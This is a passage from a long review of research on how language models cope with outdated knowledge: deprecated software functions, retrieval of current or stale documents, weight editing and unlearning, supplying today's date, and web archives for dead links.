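For each change, the model had to write a short working example. In the first test, the prompt contained only a brief notice of the change. In the second, it also contained the official documentation, with the function's inputs and usage notes. In the third, the model also had to reason step by step and check its code against the documentation before answering. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each example used the update at all, then ran the ones that did on the exact package version.

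| What the model received | Examples that used the update | Of those, examples that ran | Of all examples, those that used the update and ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short notice | 74.6% | 42.6% | 34% |
| Notice and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% | 58% |
| The same, with reasoning and a self-check | 95.0% | 73.9% | 67% |

The study's two best-known figures, 42.55% and 66.36%, leave out the examples in which the model ignored the update. The last column includes them, using the paper's counts for all 2,970 examples. The other columns give the three kinds of change equal weight, so multiplying them doesn't give exactly the same result. Ashik and colleagues report an 11.33% gain from reasoning and self-checking, but that is relative to the earlier rate. The gain is about 7.5 percentage points, nearly all of it from the self-check.

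Changed functions were the hardest. With documentation, 58% of the examples that adopted a changed function ran, compared with 77% of those that adopted a replacement for a deprecated function. Many of the replacements existed before December 2023, so the models may have known them.

More text did not always help, either. CodeLlama-13B wrote 44 working examples for the 128 changed functions when given the short notice, and 17 when given the documentation.

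Even in the third test, 195 examples did not use the update. In 42.1% of these, the model left out the change, in 16.4% it used only the old function, and in 12.3% it mixed old and new. For example, NumPy 2.0.0 introduced `numpy.unique_values`, but GPT-4o mini used `unique_values` as a variable name while calling the old `numpy.unique`. When models failed to adopt a new function, they most often made up a different one.

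Another 781 examples used the update but did not run. Wrong inputs caused 26.6% of these failures, and false assumptions about what the function does caused 16%. Nearly half were unrelated to the update, mostly ordinary mistakes such as syntax errors, which a stronger model would make less often. In the third test, GPT-4o mini got about 80% of all the examples right, while the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model got 39%. The study is therefore good evidence that supplying documentation can fail, but its percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

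### Stronger models, search tools and coding agents

Misra and colleagues gave larger models documentation for the GitChameleon 2.0 problems, which require code for a stated package version. For each problem, a search program fetched the three most similar pages from a store of 536. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 48.5% to 58.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 48.8% to 56.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.0% to 56.7%. Claude 4 Sonnet did best, at 59.4%.

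The search caused some of the remaining failures because it found only about half of the relevant pages. The models also had to use the documentation to distinguish between several versions they had already learned, rather than to learn something new.

Letting a model search the web for itself gave worse results. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems from memory, but only 23.9% to 33.5% as an agent that could search but not run code, depending on the search tool. The agent format may explain some of that drop. When the agent could also run its code, it solved up to 50.0%. Coding assistants with internet access did slightly better than the models alone in some cases and no better in others. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 48.8%, the same as the model without tools.

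Results for 2026 models are more encouraging but come from an easier task. GPT-5.4 chose far fewer vulnerable package versions when Wang and colleagues put suitable versions in its prompt. The model only had to copy a version number, whereas adapting to a changed function requires writing new code.

Supplying current documentation helps only if the agent opens it. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) studied what coding agents read and wrote while working on real projects. The agents mostly opened instruction files they had been told to follow, such as AGENTS.md, and notes they had written themselves, whereas studies of retrieval usually assume that software will fetch reference pages for the model. The researchers saw no case of an agent checking documentation against the code. Where they could see the order of changes, the documentation changed after the code, so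 an agent that reads a project's documentation between the two changes gets the old description.

Models make some errors even when memory plays no part. *NEOQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to invent news stories, people and organisations, so that the models it tested could not answer from memory. These models read the invented articles and chose among seven answers, one of which was that the articles did not give enough information to answer the question.

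In one article, a blogger doubts whether a food certification scheme will be robust enough. A question about what the blogger doubted about the scheme's cost has no answer, because the article mentions no such doubt. On a sample of the questions, GPT-4 Turbo got 88% right when it had to combine two facts from the articles, but only 15% when the question contained a false detail like the one about cost. The best open model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, scored 79.4% and 38.6% respectively.

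Documentation can mislead in the same way, since the pages for successive versions of a function differ by a detail or two. A model that overlooks small mismatches will treat the wrong version's page as the right one. Long prompts make this worse. In the same study, accuracy fell as Glockner and colleagues added irrelevant articles, and most of the drop came with the first 20. The models tested are now old, and the larger ones lost less accuracy.

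### When the page itself is out of date

Retrieval can also make a correct answer wrong, as old articles sometimes did in Dai and colleagues' news test. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and online platform rules where official sources had reversed an earlier position. They asked models about each case with and without an outdated passage.

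In Llama and Qwen, two families of open models, the outdated passage changed 30% and 37% of answers from right to wrong when the prompt did not tell the models to trust it. When the prompt told them to follow the passage, the shares rose to 66% and 75%. Across four open models and four subjects, the share ranged from 17% to 91%.

The same models followed current passages in 97% to 100% of trials. The models tested by Ashik and colleagues often ignored the update, but their task was different. Using a changed function means getting its name, inputs and behaviour right in new code, which takes more steps than copying a changed rule into a short answer. On factual questions, these models seem to accept nearly any passage, so the answer depends mostly on which passage the search returns.

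Dating the old passage helped only modestly. Stating when the old evidence stopped applying worked much better, and the larger models then switched to the current answer almost every time. With only a publication date, the model has to work out whether anything has changed since, and it may have no way of knowing. Few web pages include the date their information stopped applying, so somebody has to add it. Ahmed and colleagues also found that recent medical reversals were harder for models than long-established ones, as one would expect if the training text mostly held the old advice.

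Outdated passages can reach the prompt because a search index still lists pages that have been changed or removed, or because old copies on other sites rank above the current page.

A store may also hold several versions of one page because users need different ones. Most search programs rank pages by how similar they are to the question, which doesn't reliably separate the pages for two versions of a function because they are nearly identical. Sorting by date doesn't solve this problem either. *VersionRAG* (2025) points out that Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and that the documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10.

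A function may appear in one version's documentation and be missing from the next with no notice of its removal, so the change shows up only when the two are compared. The removal of `scipy.histogram` was nearly such a case for a time, because the first release notes for SciPy 1.12.0 did not mention it.

*VersionRAG* uses a graph that records which document belongs to which version and what changed between versions. The tests used 869 questions about open-source software and 547 about amended British legislation. A much simpler method labels every document with its version and searches only those with the right label. It answered 85.5% of questions correctly, compared with 86.1% for a version with the graph, a difference well within chance. For most document stores, correct version labels probably matter more than elaborate software, provided the user or program states which version is wanted.

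Adding a correction to old material works less well than replacing it. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) covers systems that process a long document once and store the result, so the model doesn't have to reread it for every question. When the document changes, software can search the stored updates and add the relevant one to the prompt. In tests on patient records, the search ranked the correct update first however many there were. But on questions that combined two facts, the answers still ended up at least 64 points below those of a model given the full text. The model's limited reasoning may explain some of the gap.

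### Editing the weights

Model editing changes a small part of what a model has learned without retraining it. Lin and colleagues tested ten editing methods on deprecated Python functions, using three small code models (Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeGemma and DeepSeek-Coder) with 1.3 to 3 billion weights. They started from Chong Wang and others' list of 145 deprecated functions and their replacements, and kept only prompts for which the unedited model produced the old function all three times. That left about 70 to 75 functions and at least 900 prompts per model.

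The most successful of the existing methods, AdaLoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices in the attention modules, the parts of the network that relate each token to earlier ones. It trains them on the code before the call, with the new function as the right answer. Because it edits every layer, it also disturbs unrelated knowledge. Lin and colleagues therefore scored how much each layer matters for a given function:

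Sᵢ = (1/n) × Σⱼ (∂L/∂wᵢⱼ)²

Here L is the model's error on the tokens of the new function's name, wᵢⱼ is the j-th weight in layer i, and n is the number of weights in that layer that the method may change. A high score means small changes in the layer would strongly affect the answer. Layers that score high for every function probably hold general knowledge, so the revised method, AdaLoRA-L, leaves them unchanged and edits only the other layers that score high for the function in question. In Qwen2.5-Coder it protected 8 of the 36 layers and edited 8 others.

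Lin and colleagues tested edits with four kinds of prompt: the original prompt, the same code in different words, other real code where the model had used the same old function, and unrelated code, for which the answer should not change. The table gives the share of Qwen2.5-Coder's answers that contained the right function.

| Method | Original prompt | Reworded | Other code, same function | Unrelated code |
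|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7% | 5.1% | 2.6% | 99.3% |
| ROME | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.4% | 43.8% |
| GRACE | 97.8% | 6.3% | 2.8% | 99.2% |
| AdaLoRA | 98.1% | 89.5% | 71.4% | 49.2% |
| AdaLoRA-L | 98.2% | 90.8% | 74.3% | 88.1% |
| Replacing the call in the output | 97.8% | 84.4% | 97.2% | 99.2% |

ROME, a method for changing facts such as the name of a president, failed almost completely on code. Such facts have a clear subject and object, while the link between a piece of code and the function that should follow it is much vaguer. GRACE, which stores each correction in an added lookup module, had almost no effect beyond the exact prompt used for the correction.

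The last row's method, from Chong Wang and others, leaves the model unchanged. A program scans the code the model writes for functions on the list. When it finds one, it deletes everything from that call onward, inserts the new function's name and lets the model continue. This method beat AdaLoRA-L on other code and on unrelated code.

Lin and colleagues argue that editing is better at getting the whole call right, including its inputs. This is clearly true on the original prompts, where 63.9% of AdaLoRA-L's lines matched the real code exactly, compared with 22.8% for the replacement program. The advantage disappeared on other code, where AdaLoRA-L matched 21.4% of lines and the replacement program 22.8%. Exact matching is a strict test, because a different line can be just as correct, but the results on other code still matter because users would bring code that was not used for the editing.

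### Unlearning and its side effects

Editing trains a model to give one particular replacement, while unlearning only makes the old answer less likely, without specifying a replacement. Liu and colleagues prefer unlearning because a programming problem usually has several good solutions, as in their example of `torch.norm`.

They compared eight unlearning methods on three small code models. The best overall, gradient difference, raises the model's error on completions that use a deprecated function and lowers it on other completions the model had already produced for the same prompts. The share of completions with a deprecated function fell from 28–34% to 2–5%, while scores on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, barely changed. A harsher method, which trains the model on random labels, cut deprecated calls in Qwen2.5-Coder to 0.03% but also cut its HumanEval score from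 51.8% to 0.6%.

Gradient difference had side effects. On average, a model afterwards repeated only about a third of the other functions it had suggested for a prompt. Some of the others would have dropped out by chance, because the researchers drew just five answers each time. They give no figure for an unedited model for comparison.

Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, count such answers differently. An unlearning method called PROD cut StarCoder2's deprecated calls from 57.4% to 11.7%, but the answers with neither the old function nor its official replacement rose from 35.4% to 69.7%. For Tran and colleagues those are mismatches. They added a term to the training objective that rewards the replacement:

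loss = L(forget) + λ × [ −ln σ(a(new) − a(old)) ]

L(forget) is the ordinary unlearning objective, λ sets the weight of the added term, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The quantities a(new) and a(old) are the average log-probabilities per token of the code with the new function and the code with the old one. The added term shrinks as the new code becomes more likely than the old. With this term, 51.6% of the answers used the official replacement, up from 18.6%, and deprecated calls fell to 4.2%. The model's HumanEval score was 15.2%, compared with 18.0% before any unlearning.

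An answer that uses some third function is a success if it solves the problem. Neither study can show whether it does, because both compared the text of the answers on these prompts and did not run the code.

The studies disagree more sharply about damage from editing. Lin and colleagues found that AdaLoRA-L left Qwen2.5-Coder's HumanEval score almost unchanged, at 46.3% compared with 46.9%. When Liu and colleagues used the same method as a baseline, the score fell from 51.8% to 4.3%, and DeepSeek-Coder's fell from 57.3% to zero. Three people, including Guancheng Lin, worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the difference. The first study reports the effects of editing per edit, while the second describes editing on a large scale. The most likely reason is that one correction does little harm, but the harm adds up when many corrections change the same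 weights.

Functions deprecated after a model's cutoff most need fixing, but they were harder to unlearn. After unlearning with gradient difference, StarCoder2 still used these functions at a rate of 16.0%, compared with 3.5% for functions deprecated earlier. For DeepSeek-Coder, the rates were 12.2% and 1.7%. The later group had only three functions for StarCoder2 and seven for DeepSeek-Coder, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain. Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because the training text showed the functions only as normal, accepted code.

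### Cost, coverage and speed

| Method | Work for each change | Extra cost per answer | Which models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current documents in the prompt | Refresh the page and its version label | A longer prompt, and often a search | Any |
| Replacing calls in the output | Add a pair to the list | Up to about twice the time | Any |
| Editing (AdaLoRA-L) | About 4 seconds of computing, plus examples and tests | None | Only with access to the weights |
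| Unlearning | 4 to 12 hours of computing for a batch of about 80 functions | None | Only with access to the weights |

The doubled time in the second row comes from a test in which nearly every prompt triggered a replacement. Ordinary code would trigger fewer replacements, but the program would still have to check each answer before showing it.

Computing time is a small part of the effort of editing. Liang and colleagues counted about 33 functions added or changed per Rust release, and at 4 seconds each the edits would take a little over two minutes. People would still have to find the changes, collect examples of the new calls and check that nothing else had broken. The edits also apply to only one set of weights, so when the developer trains a new model from the usual mixture of old and new code, someone has to test it and probably correct it again.

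The lists used to edit models also go out of date. All three studies of editing and unlearning start from the same 145 pairs, which cover NumPy only up to version 1.26.4. Ashik and colleagues collected 44 changes from NumPy 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 alone, and a model edited with the whole list would have missed all of them. Tests go out of date too. *Generative Compilation* (2026) describes a method that feeds a compiler's error messages to a model while it writes. It includes 30 tasks built from Rust packages that had released new versions in the previous six months. Such tasks stop measuring new knowledge once a later model has trained on those releases.

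Editing the model's memory also suits only references with a known replacement. Deprecated functions usually have one, but dead links often don't, and far more pages disappear than functions. For links and papers, it makes more sense to search and then check each address before the user sees it.

For software, the strongest argument for supplying documents is that users run different versions. Editing the model's memory changes the answer for everybody, including a programmer who maintains an old project where the new function does not exist. A document store can keep the pages for both versions, and a program can read the installed version from the project's files and fetch the matching pages.

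## Telling a model today's date

Software can also put today's date in the prompt. A model has no clock, so without the date it can't work out how old its knowledge is. It also needs a rough estimate of when its training data ends and which of the facts it learned are likely to have changed since then.

A formula that Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, use as a simple baseline puts the three together:

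chance that a fact has changed = 1 − e^(−ρ × (today − cutoff))

Here ρ is the number of times a year the fact changed before the cutoff. Suppose a company replaces its chief executive every four years on average, so that ρ is 0.25, and the model's cutoff was 18 months ago. The chance that the name it learned is out of date is 1 − e^(−0.375), or 31%. The model would estimate this chance as zero if it treated its cutoff as today's date, and as 46% if it placed its cutoff a year too early.

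### The year a model assumes

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* uses two methods to measure which year a model assumes it is. The first asks the model directly. The second gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "In 2027 there", and compares the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". The model's assumed year is the earliest one for which the past tense is less likely. For 13 models with no instruction training, that year was on average about ten months from the end of the training data.

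Putting a different year in the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message) changed the answer to a direct question about the current year in 94.6% of cases, but changed the year implied by the verbs in only 1.7%. A model that correctly reports the year as 2026 may therefore still write about 2025 as if it were in the future.

### How a date gets into the prompt

Software often gives a model today's date, so nobody has to type it. Open models come with a chat template, code that turns a conversation into the text the model receives, and many templates insert the current date. Companies may also add the date on their own servers. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 had access to the date even with an empty system prompt. Otherwise, a user can write the date in the question, or an agent can fetch it with a tool.

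A developer may not know whether a model has been told today's date. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested models through a reseller, and GPT-5.5 gave the correct date in all seven checks, while GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 did not.

### Vietnam's new provinces

Phan and Nguyen's benchmark is the most thorough test of how telling a model the date affects its answers. It uses Vietnam's reorganization of July 1, 2025, which cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards with 3,321. Hòa Hiệp commune, for example, moved from Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu province to Ho Chi Minh City. Official tables give the right answer for every ward. Because 11 provinces stayed as they were, the researchers could also check whether a prompt changed answers that should have stayed the same.

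One study tested 67 models by asking which province a ward is in, using its old address. Each question came in three forms: with no hint, with an opening such as "as of" and a recent month, and with a mention of the 2025 reorganisation. A model counted as knowing the reform if, when the question mentioned the reorganisation, it gave only the new province for at least half of 80 affected wards. Twenty models passed, and the true number may be higher because three others returned too many empty answers to count.

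With no hint, 14 of those 20 models named only the new province for at most 11% of the wards. Adding only a date raised the figure to 100% for six of the 20. Weaker models gained less. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 45% and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 20%.

Some Claude models scored low on the strict count because they often named both provinces. With the date added, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the new province alone for only 14% of the wards, but the share of its answers naming only the old one fell from 92% to 10%.

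To test whether naming an abolished district in the question prompts an answer from the old map, Phan and Nguyen asked about wards by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then mostly put the new province first, so the wording of the question explains much of the effect for these two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

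### Where the date goes

The position of the date mattered a lot. Phan and Nguyen tested this on 80 wards and did not name the old province in the question, so the model had to recall it. The table gives the share of answers that named only the old province.

| Date in the prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Answers with only the old province |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off or on | 78–100% |
| "Today is..." in the system prompt | Off | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models |
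| Earlier message or tool result | Off | 69–99% |
| "As of..." in the question | Off | 10–86% for seven of eight models, 1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| "Today is..." in the system prompt | On | 70–78% for GPT-6 and Kimi-K3, 29–49% for GPT-6-Luna and Muse-Glimmer |
| "As of..." in the question | On | None for seven of eight models, 31% for Muse-Glimmer |

Chat templates put the date in the system prompt, where it did little for most models without reasoning. Phan and Nguyen suggest that a date in the system prompt may only tell the model when "now" is, while a date in the question limits what the question is about. Wording also matters. Moving the same "today is" sentence into the question helped six of eight models, while "as of" helped all eight.

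A date tool helped even less. Without an instruction to use it, five of six models never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29% of the questions and then gave the old province every time. With reasoning on and an instruction to use the tool, 29% of its answers still named only the old province.

These comparisons are less certain than the main result. Phan and Nguyen designed them after seeing the first data and ran each one once. The 80 wards come from only 24 old provinces, so a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. In repeated runs of a related test, overall rates varied by up to 10 percentage points. Putting "as of" in the question still helped all six models retested on 300 wards, though by only 12 points for the preview of Tencent's HY4.

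### Why the older fact wins

The cause is probably the same as for old package versions. The model has learned both facts, but its training text contains many more examples of the older one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, looked for such cases among 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024, such as a new head of government, company chief or sports coach. For each change, they compared the probabilities that four open models gave to the old and new names, with and without a date in the question.

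The study excluded name changes where the model gave the new name a very low probability even with a date, since the model may never have learned it. In 4.1% to 10.3% of the remaining cases, depending on the model, the model favored the old name without a date but the new name with one. Putting a short date at the start of the question led the model to favor the new name in 61% to 81% of these cases, while an instruction to give the most up-to-date fact did so in only 15% to 42%.

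These recoverable cases are a small part of the problem. Llama-3.1-8B preferred the old name in slightly more than half of the 8,746 changes. Only 596 of those cases, about one in eight, passed the test for having a newer fact that a date could bring out.

The study provides only limited evidence about ordinary use. The models had no instruction training, and the researchers compared probabilities instead of reading answers because the models often wrote something other than a name. The dates also fell within the new office-holder's term, but today's date may come after a further change that is missing from the model's training data.

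### What a date cannot bring out

Telling a model today's date can only make it use information already in its weights. Phan and Nguyen ran 26 open models themselves, and 25 of them gave the new province for at most 5% of the wards, regardless of what the question said.

A model can also know the outline of a change without knowing its details. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer could give the new province for 68% to 84% of the affected wards, but the new name for at most 4% of renamed wards. Similarly, a model might know that a package had a major new release without knowing how any particular function changed.

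Hints can also produce false updates. When the question mentioned the reorganisation, MiniMax-M3, which had no knowledge of it, went from 0% to 43% correct, probably by guessing a likely neighbouring province. Giving only the date led to far fewer such guesses, but it made Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 move some wards that had not changed province into a neighbouring one, which lowered their accuracy on those questions by about 20 points. The equivalent for references would be a model that replaces a working function with an invented newer one.

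Nobody seems to have run the Vietnamese test on references. Giving the date is most likely to help with calls such as `scipy.histogram`, when the model's training text includes both the old examples and the notice of removal. But Cipollone and colleagues found that naming the package version did not improve models' choice of function, so the gain may be small. A date will seldom help with dead links, because training text rarely records that a page has gone, and it can't fix a citation of a paper that never existed.

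### Side effects on unrelated questions

Adding a date slightly changes answers that have nothing to do with time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave nine models the same tests with every date in 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, with a maximum of 6, and 7.8 points on school mathematics, with a maximum of 14. No date was consistently better, and rewording the system prompt had about as much effect.

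*The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) compared the answers models gave when told different dates between 2024 and 2026. Changing the date typically switched 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, but the switches mostly cancelled out, and the overall score moved by about 2 points. Changing the date by a single day switched 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing how many questions the computer processes at once.

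That is a minor drawback for a user who needs current information, but it matters to anyone measuring how quickly references go out of date. If researchers put the same questions to a model with frozen weights every six months, a template that inserts today's date will change the answers. They would have to fix the date in the main test and vary it in a separate one. None of the eleven evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default.

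### Can a model tell what it doesn't know?

The formula at the start of this section needs a cutoff, and models don't reliably know their own. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* tests this with 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation figures and share prices. Each model first had to choose the right value from a short list. In a separate question, it had to choose a value and say whether it knew the answer or was guessing.

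GPT-5 got 76% of the facts right but claimed to know only 38%. The 76% excludes facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's figure, and guessing would score about 27%. Among the facts GPT-5 said it didn't know, it still picked the right value 61% of the time. Two small Qwen models claimed to know about 70% of the facts but got only 36% to 37% right.

Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing after the second quarter of 2021, but for another seven quarters it claimed knowledge at more than half its earlier rate. It disclaimed knowledge of 78% of the facts from after its knowledge ended, while GPT-5 disclaimed every fact from after its own measured knowledge ended. The facts all concern one country's economy and most are precise numbers, and a model may be more confident about the name of a function or a web address.

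Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a fact has changed since the cutoff, rather than asking the model. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the model's internal values while the model answers. The researchers used 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, company chairs and owners.

The probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen changed fact above a randomly chosen unchanged one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.80 to 0.93 on six models, while methods based on the model's confidence averaged 0.49 to 0.56. Outdated answers are hard to catch by confidence because the model learned them well when they were true.

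A network can't contain news from after its training, so the probe must pick up something else, such as signs of how often a kind of fact changes. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, the probe scored 0.91 and the change-rate formula alone scored 0.71. In a simulation where software could check only a fifth of the answers, the probe caught 63% of the outdated ones and the formula 49%.

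The formula may be more useful in practice than the probe. It needs only a record of past changes, which release notes provide for software, whereas the probe needs access to the model's internals and has only been tried on models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Hossain and colleagues also trained a detector, but theirs looked for questions where the model had learned a newer answer and still gave the older one. It scored only 0.47 to 0.66. So far, a program may be able to predict which answers to look up, but it can't identify the ones that telling the model the date would be enough to correct.

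### Asking for an earlier date

Some users need past information, such as the law that applied in 2019 or the documentation for an old version of a package. Giving a model an earlier date does not remove what it learned about later events. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, telling GPT-5 to answer as of a past date cut how often it claimed to know the outcome from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy stayed at about 75%.

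Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, told Llama-3.3-70B to behave as if its knowledge ended in or before the year of a historical event, then asked whether the event had ever happened. It correctly answered "no" 72% of the time, and 90% of the time when the prompt made it first restate its cutoff and then recall one relevant dated fact. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. It cut GPT-4o's success rate from 51% to 25% on questions where later events mattered only indirectly, perhaps because the reasoning brought up those events. Someone who needs the 2019 text of a law should fetch that text rather than tell a model to answer as if it were 2019.

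### Does a date make a model search or warn?

For questions about events after the cutoff, giving a model today's date can at most prompt it to look up the answer or warn that its answer may be out of date. Developers already try to encourage this with instructions. Amani and colleagues extracted the system prompt of GPT-4.1 mini, which instructs the model to search when outdated information would have serious consequences and gives an old version of a software library as an example.

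How well models follow such instructions varies. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 questions from news published on November 17 and 18, 2025, after the models' cutoffs as far as they knew, and 200 about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 90% to 92% of the news questions and only 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched for 20% of the news questions. It was right 38 of the 39 times it did so, but it usually chose "not enough information" instead of using the tool. (The prompt told Mistral Small and Grok to search only for current or obscure information, and a coding error kept that sentence from GPT-5 mini.)

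Much of this skill depends on how the question is worded. About 58% of the news questions contained a time cue (a year or a word such as "recent"), compared with one of the 200 others. Pathirage and Srijomkwan score each model from −1 to 1 by taking the share of news questions it searched for and got right, then subtracting the share on which it ignored its lack of knowledge. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without. Requests for a function or a link rarely contain a time cue, so models may search for them less often than for news.

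Letting a model decide whether to search can make its answers about current topics less complete. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) compared a GPT model that could choose whether to search with one that nearly always searched. On questions about current trends, the model that could choose covered 51% of the relevant topics on average, while the other covered 72%. Both answered every simple factual question correctly, and the model that could choose did so without searching at all.

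Models give warnings less often than they search. In the Vietnamese test, when the question included no date, Claude Fable 5.1 gave the old province and then mentioned the change in 70% of its answers. Hardly any answers from models outside the Claude family mentioned both. The prompt asked for the name only, which discourages explanations, but when Phan and Nguyen removed that request for three models, 95% to 100% of the answers still named only the old province.

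None of these studies changed only the date and counted the searches or warnings that followed. A simple test would be to ask a coding assistant for a package version with the date set to one month after its training cutoff, and then to two years after. If giving the date works as developers hope, the assistant should check the package index or add a warning much more often in the second case.

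## Web archives and permanent identifiers

Even a model that has today's date, searches the web and checks every link can't show a page that has been taken offline. A web archive can, if somebody saved the page while it was online. Permanent identifiers help when a source has moved to a new address.

### How a snapshot repairs a link

The Wayback Machine gets most of its snapshots from crawlers, programs that follow links and store the pages they find. Anyone can also add a page by submitting its address to Save Page Now, a free service. In *Lost, But Preserved*, Alam and Graham (2025) put the total intake at more than 1.8 billion addresses a day.

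Every snapshot has its own address, made up of the archive's address, a 14-digit date and time, and the address of the original page. In an example from Garg and colleagues, the digits 20020120142510 lead to the home page of example.com as it was on January 20, 2002, at 14:25:10. A reader with a dead link can enter it on the Wayback Machine's site, pick a date and see the old page.

Software can look up old versions of a page through the Memento protocol, a standard that most public web archives support. A program sends the page's original address and a date, and the archive returns a snapshot from around that date. The program can also request a list of every snapshot of the page. The list for example.com had 590,889 entries between January 2002 and April 2023.

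Because archives share the protocol, a program can search several of them at once. Alam and Graham searched this way for the Smithsonian Institution's home page and found about 19,000 snapshots, 13,263 in the Wayback Machine and the rest in ten other archives. Few pages have so many snapshots, because archives visit popular sites more often. An obscure page may have one or none.

A snapshot can also be nearly empty, because a crawler may store a page's layout but miss the text that scripts load afterwards. Garg and colleagues say this often happens with Twitter pages.

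### How many dead pages have a copy

For the Internet Archive's 2026 analysis, Sawood Alam searched the Wayback Machine for the addresses from earlier studies of link rot. The table's last column gives the share of dead addresses that the archive held.

| Sample | Addresses | Dead | Dead but saved | Share of the dead that is saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, all addresses | 5.4 million | 26% | 16% | 62% |
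| Pew, general web pages | 1 million | 27% | 13% | 48% |
| Links in 2013 *New York Times* articles | 88,000 | 40% | 38% | 95% |
| Old Dominion sample | 27.3 million | 65% | 65% | 100% |

Of Pew's 5.4 million addresses, 56% were live and had a snapshot in the Wayback Machine, 18% were live without one, and 10% were dead without one. Nearly a quarter of the live pages therefore had no snapshot, and the Wayback Machine will have no copy of them if they go offline before a crawler reaches them.

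The two bottom rows are weak evidence about the web as a whole. Alam could not get the data from Zittrain's team, so the *Times* links came from articles already in the Wayback Machine. Alam acknowledges that pages linked from an archived article are more likely to be archived too.

The Old Dominion sample came from the archive's own index, so 100% of its addresses were bound to be archived. Even so, that figure overstates how much was preserved, because the archive may hold only an error message for the addresses that never returned a success code.

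Pew's general sample has a less obvious bias toward archived pages, because its pages came from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive has been adding recent Common Crawl data to the Wayback Machine. As a result, nearly all the dead pages from 2021 to 2023 had a copy. If we leave out those three years and use Pew's yearly losses for the rest, the share of dead pages with an archived copy falls from 48% to about 40%.

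For 2013 alone, the Internet Archive held 38% of the dead pages, or about 15% of all pages from that year. Alam's opening summary mistakenly gives 15% as the share of dead pages saved. The archive's help page about publishers repeats the mistake, which makes the archive look much less useful than it is.

The Common Crawl inflow is partly an advantage for language models, because they learn from the same crawls. An address that a model learned from a 2022 crawl probably has a snapshot, even if the page has since gone offline. For older addresses, a snapshot depends more on whether the archive's own crawlers happened to visit.

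Alam did not search other archives, and doing so would raise the coverage a little. The analysis also relied on status codes, so it counted soft 404s as live pages.

### Saving a copy when citing

A crawler's snapshot may date from months before or after an author read the page. Perma.cc, a service that Harvard Law School's library built for legal citations, lets the author choose when to capture the page. The author submits a page, and the service stores a snapshot and returns a short address for the footnote.

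A citation that gives only the address of an archived copy will fail if the archive closes. Robust Links, a convention for writing links in web pages, avoids this by storing the original address, the snapshot's address and the date of the citation together. If the snapshot's address stops working, a program can use the original address and the date to look for a copy in another archive.

The largest repair effort is on Wikipedia, where bots have saved copies of cited sources since 2015. Another bot, InternetArchiveBot, finds dead links and tries to replace them with snapshots. According to Alam and Graham, it had fixed more than 23 million broken links on Wikipedia's language editions by September 2025. The Internet Archive's 2026 analysis gives more than 30 million, but that count covers hundreds of wikis and includes the work of a second bot, WaybackMedic, so the two figures can't be compared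 to measure growth.

The bots still miss many links. *MegaWika 2* (2025), a collection of Wikipedia articles and their sources, notes that the bot that saves sources checks only edits, so it misses old links in an article unless someone edits that page. Technical barriers on some sites also keep the bots from saving anything.

One person can run a system that saves web pages automatically. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (Yorulmazlar, 2026) describes a script that collected the links on a school's website and submitted them to the Wayback Machine. It ran about 580 times between January and April 2026 on GitHub, which hosts code and can run it on a schedule. Each run lasted about four hours, but a full pass over the site would have taken 10 to 12, so the script shuffled the links each time to give them all an equal chance of being submitted.

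GitHub then switched the schedule off, as it does after 60 days without activity in a public project. Yorulmazlar noticed 12 days later. By then the script had saved many pages dozens of times, without checking whether the snapshots were complete. Yorulmazlar concludes that website software should save the old version whenever a page changes, which would avoid the gaps and the redundant copies.

### Identifiers that survive a move

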